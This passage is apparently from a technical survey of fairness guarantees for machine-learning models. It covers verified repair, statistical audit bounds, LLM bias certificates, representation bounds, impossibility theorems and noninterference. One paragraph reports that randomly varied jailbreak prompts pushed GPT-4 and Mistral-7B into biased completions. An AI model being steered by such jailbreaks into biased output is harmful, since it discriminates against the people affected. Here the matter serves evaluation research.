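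*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to repair a biased network with a provable guarantee. The method computes bounds on the network's activations over all inputs similar to a known biased case, trains the earlier layers to tighten those bounds, and then solves for new final-layer weights that give all these inputs the same decision. The guarantee covers only the repaired cases and the inputs similar to them. In broader tests, fairness improved by an average of 95.93% on the full datasets and 93.16% over the whole input space, compared with 71.44% and 72.67% for the best earlier method. These test results don't guarantee fair decisions for individuals outside the repaired sets.

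Proofs like this become less precise as networks grow. Ma and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that computes, in effect,

y = 1 − 0.1 max(0, x₁ + 6x₂) − 0.1 max(0, x₁ − 6x₂)

where x₁ lies between 0 and 8 and x₂ between −1 and 1. Each of the two maxima can reach 14, so a method that tracks their ranges separately concludes that y could fall to 1 − 2.8 = −1.8. But one maximum needs x₂ = 1 to reach 14 and the other needs x₂ = −1. The lowest value y can really take is −0.6. Over many layers, such errors can accumulate until the limits no longer rule anything out. The networks that Ruoss and colleagues certified in their main experiments had at most one hidden layer of 20 neurons in the encoder.

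Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, extended individual fairness certificates to images and raised certified fairness by up to 90%. They used a generative model to define which images are similar, so the certificate depends on how well that model captures relevant variation, such as changes in skin colour.

### What a clean test of 1,500 pairs proves

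Nobody has proofs of this kind for a large language model. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lumos* that the methods for producing such proofs don't scale to modern models, lose too much precision, and need access to weights that companies keep private. They conclude that the strongest attainable guarantees for deployed models are statistical.

The simplest statistical guarantee comes from a test with no failures. Suppose the decision changes in a share p of all matched pairs. The probability that n independent pairs show no change is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

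(1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.002

An auditor who finds no changed decisions in 1,500 pairs can be 95% confident that the true rate of changed decisions is below about 0.2%. A bank with a million applications a year could still make nearly 2,000 decisions a year that depend on the name. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million pairs with no changed decisions.

In Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage audit, decisions differed in 22 of 1,500 pairs. If the pairs were independent, the same kind of calculation puts the true rate between about 0.9% and 2.2%.

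Independence matters because repeated material makes a test look larger than it is. The 24,024 pairs in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues came from only 6,006 job postings. If the model's response depends mainly on the posting, the audit has closer to 6,006 independent observations. The programming language *Lumos* lets auditors define a distribution of prompts and draw independent samples from it.

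The limit also applies only to the distribution that the auditor sampled. If one unusual kind of application makes up 0.1% of cases, 1,500 random pairs have a 22% chance of including none of them. The model could then change its decision in every such case and still pass. The test gives no bound for a different prompt, country or set of names, because each creates a different distribution.

### Certificates for language models

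Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, apply the same idea to written answers. They put the same randomly drawn text before two prompts that differ only in a demographic term, collect the model's answers, and use an automatic detector to decide whether the answers show bias. They repeat this 50 times and compute a 95% confidence interval for the probability of an unbiased result.

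With only 50 samples, even if every result is unbiased, the certified range for the probability of an unbiased result is 93% to 100%, so the certificate can't distinguish a model that is biased 5% of the time from one that never is. Most models got about this range when the added text was random tokens.

The certificates were more informative with altered versions of known jailbreaks. In these tests, each model completed 250 unfinished sentences about professions, once for a man and once for a woman. GPT-4 gave unbiased results 99.8% of the time with no added text and 99.9% with the main jailbreak unaltered. When the jailbreak varied at random, the average certified range for GPT-4's rate of unbiased results fell to between 80% and 96%. For the small model Mistral-7B, the range was 22% to 42%. A fixed benchmark missed GPT-4's weakness because it used only one version of the jailbreak.

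The detector agreed with human judges in 76% of cases, so the certificates bound the probability that the detector finds no bias. A person might judge differently. Refusals count as unbiased, which explains some of the good results for GPT-4, Claude and Llama. Each range is an average over many separate certificates, and at 95% confidence, up to 12 or 13 out of 250 could be expected to miss the true value.

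Any certificate also no longer holds once a developer changes the weights, since both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can widen demographic gaps. Demir and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Choi and others that may partly address this. It trains the reward model under fairness constraints and bounds how much less fair the fine-tuned model can become.

Outsiders may also have to trust the firm that produces the certificate. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examines cryptographic systems that let a firm prove fairness without revealing its model. Certificates of group fairness rely on a reference dataset, which a dishonest firm can forge. One system, FairProof, avoids this by giving each client a certificate for their own decision, but it can't issue these until the model is in use, so a regulator gets no assurance before launch.

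### A limit on the gap for any later classifier

A company that shares data may want a guarantee that covers every model the recipients might train on it. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) provides one for demographic parity. Its encoder is a decision tree that sorts people into a limited number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same representation. A later classifier receives only the cell, so it must treat everyone in that cell alike.

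Suppose there are three cells:

| Cell | Share of group 0 | Share of group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 20% | 40% |

A classifier that tries to favour group 0 as much as possible would select cell 1, where the gap is 20 points. Adding cell 2 leaves the gap at 20, and adding cell 3 removes it. No classifier can do worse than 20 points, however complicated it is. In general,

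selection gap ≤ 2B − 1

where B is the accuracy of the best possible guess of someone's group from their cell, averaged over the two groups. Here B is 60%. With an ordinary neural encoder, nobody can compute B, because a better probe might always exist. With a few cells, it is enough to count people. Jovanović and colleagues replace the observed shares with upper confidence limits, which gives a bound that holds with 95% confidence.

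In a test on health records, with age as the forbidden factor, one classifier had an accuracy of 79.3% and a fairness gap of 26.2 points. The certificate guaranteed that no classifier trained on these representations could have a gap above 39.1 points. The researchers then trained 24 more classifiers, half of them to discriminate as much as possible, and all had gaps below that limit. Some of the accurate ones were noticeably less fair than the original classifier, so testing only one classifier would have given false reassurance.

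The certified limits can be loose. For five other predictions that reused representations of the health data, they ranged from 12 to 73 points, and the classifier with the 73-point limit had a measured gap of at most 20. More data tightens the limits. Using a small number of cells discards information, and on the main tasks the best accuracy was up to 1.5 points below that of an unrestricted model.

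This certificate applies only if a later user has nothing except the representation. The two coins R and W from earlier reveal nothing about group membership separately but determine it together. If the shared representation contains R and the user already has W, they can select one group and reject the other entirely. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that adding a feature never reduces the harm a malicious user can do, and that two perfectly fair sets of features can become completely unfair when combined.

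### Why no representation is fair for every use

Lechner and colleagues also show that no useful representation can guarantee demographic parity in every population. If a classifier doesn't give everyone the same answer, then someone in one group gets a yes and someone in the other gets a no. In a population where half the people are like the first person and half are like the second, everyone in one group gets a yes and no one in the other does.

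This extreme population shows only that a universal guarantee is impossible, but ordinary changes can also break parity. Suppose a firm interviews everyone with at least five years of experience, and 40% of each group qualify. It then advertises at a university whose students belong mostly to group 1. Many applicants from group 1 now have little experience, so the group's interview rate falls even though neither the model nor the representation has changed. A change in the groups' relative sizes would not break parity if each group kept the same mix of applicants.

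Erasure has the same limitation. LEACE equalises the groups' mean activations on the data an engineer fits it to. If a different mix of people applies next year, the means may differ again.

Equalized odds creates another problem because it depends on what the model predicts. Suppose the same representation is used to predict who would do an office job well and who has a driving licence. Half of each group would do the job well. Having a licence is unrelated to job performance, but 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 have one. If licences can be predicted perfectly from the representation, a malicious employer can interview only people who have them. Then 60% of good candidates from group 0 get interviews, but only 40% of those from group 1 do.

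Lechner and colleagues prove a general impossibility result for two different tasks on the same population. If the groups have unequal success rates in at least one task, no representation can both allow perfect accuracy on each task and guarantee that every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds on each. This holds even when the designer knows the population exactly.

The theorem requires perfect accuracy and exact fairness against a user who wants to discriminate, but a designer may accept less. *Fair Representation* (2021) shows that a single representation can satisfy seven criteria of group fairness exactly when they don't conflict, and can guarantee approximate versions otherwise. A firm that trains a model for one known task avoids the problem of conflicting tasks, but it still has to watch for changes in who applies.

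An engineer also cannot certify inputs as fair one by one, because a feature's effect on fairness depends on the other features used with it. Lechner and colleagues construct an example with twelve people and a feature that is fair by itself. Adding this feature to one set of features raises the equalized-odds gap of the most accurate classifier from 0 to 1/3, while adding it to another set lowers the gap from 1/6 to 0.

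### Guarantees by construction

These impossibility results concern averages over a population, but a guarantee that changing A never changes the decision, with the other inputs fixed, describes the program itself and holds for any population. Computer security has studied such guarantees since 1982, when Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference. According to SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing the first part does can affect what is later visible to the other.

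Teuber and Beckert (2023), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, treat group membership as the secret and the decision as the public output. A program P with group g and other inputs u satisfies noninterference if

P(g₁, u) = P(g₂, u) for all g₁, g₂ and u

This property is counterfactual invariance when only the group field changes. The program may read the field, as long as the field never affects the result. A single run can't show a violation because the definition compares two runs. However, security researchers have built tools to prove such properties from a program's code.

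Noninterference guarantees demographic parity only if g and u are independent. It detects violations that parity misses, such as the one in the reversal world.

Some programs need an exception to the rule that a forbidden factor must not affect decisions. Teuber and Beckert consider a lender that normally requires a credit score of 6 but requires 8 from people close to retirement. They put people near retirement with scores of at least 6 but below 8 in one category and everyone else in another. Changing an applicant's age must not change the decision unless it also changes their category. A tool can then prove that age matters nowhere else, and an auditor can judge whether the exception is justified.

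To include indirect effects, Teuber and Beckert attach a causal model to the program. The combined program takes group membership and the background terms as inputs. If the hiring firm deletes A from its formula, the formula alone satisfies noninterference but the combined program doesn't. If the formula includes +3A, the combined program satisfies noninterference but the formula alone doesn't. The proof is exact in both cases, but what it establishes about real applicants depends on whether the causal model is right.

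The easiest way to get noninterference in a neural network is to keep the factor out of its input. If two matched applications become the same text before they reach the model, it computes the same probabilities for both, regardless of its size or weights. Both applications then have the same chance of each decision, and they get the same decision if the rule for choosing the answer is deterministic. This guarantee doesn't require a Lipschitz constant, and it still holds after the model is fine-tuned.

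### Blinding the decision-maker

Race-blind charging applies this principle to prosecutors. Before a prosecutor decides whether to charge someone, a clerk or a program removes race, names and other revealing details from the police report. The prosecutor can't respond to race directly if the redacted report and everything else available to them would be the same whatever the person's race.

Redaction is the difficult part, because whoever does it sees the original report. If a program replaces every revealing phrase with a blank, and reports about one group contain more such phrases, the number of blanks reveals the group. An engineer can check for this by running the program on pairs of matched reports and comparing the results word for word. If the results are identical, the guarantee is exact for that pair. Untested reports may still contain a dialect, a place name or a description that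 reveals the group.

The decision-maker must also have no other source for the removed information. A prosecutor, for example, may have seen the suspect on the news. A language model may have a stored profile of the user, and Demir and colleagues note that sensitive attributes can reach a model through such persistent memory as well as through the prompt. Removing an attribute from the prompt doesn't hide it from the model if the profile still contains it.

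Redaction can't correct what happened before someone wrote the report. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, as in the city that Kusner and colleagues describe, a prosecutor who reads perfectly redacted reports will still see more arrests of people from those neighbourhoods. Without access to data on race, the prosecutor's office would find it harder to measure or adjust for that effect.

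### Proxies that each guarantee leaves open

A certificate covers a proxy only if its definition of a matched pair, or its measure of group differences, includes that proxy. The hiring example shows how much this choice matters:

| Guarantee for the hiring firm | What it rules out | What can still depend on the group |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference for the A field | Any direct use of A | Scores, through neighbourhood and experience |
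| Individual certificate that lets A and neighbourhood vary | Changes in a certified person's decision within the permitted range | Decisions, through experience |
| Bound from swapping names | Frequent changes when names differ, for the tested distribution | Decisions, through colleges, addresses or untested names |
| Limit on the selection gap | Average gaps above the limit, in the sampled population | Any input, as long as the total gap stays below the limit |
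| Redaction | Direct responses to whatever the redaction removes | Decisions, through the remaining facts |

A regulator can therefore stop a proxy from influencing certified decisions by letting it vary freely in the definition of similarity. If neighbourhood may vary freely, a certified decision can't depend on it, but experience can still act as a proxy until the definition lets it vary too.

In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) aim for a more selective guarantee. Their method extracts the relevant concepts from a request, connects them to a reference population and a causal diagram, and removes the causal effects the user selects. The hiring firm could in principle remove the neighbourhood route and keep the experience route. They prove guarantees for removing all discriminatory effects, but these guarantees hold only in the adapted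 model of the population and under causal assumptions. If the firm's diagram leaves out family wealth, which affects both neighbourhood and experience, the proof can still be valid for the model while an effect the method was supposed to remove continues to affect real applicants.
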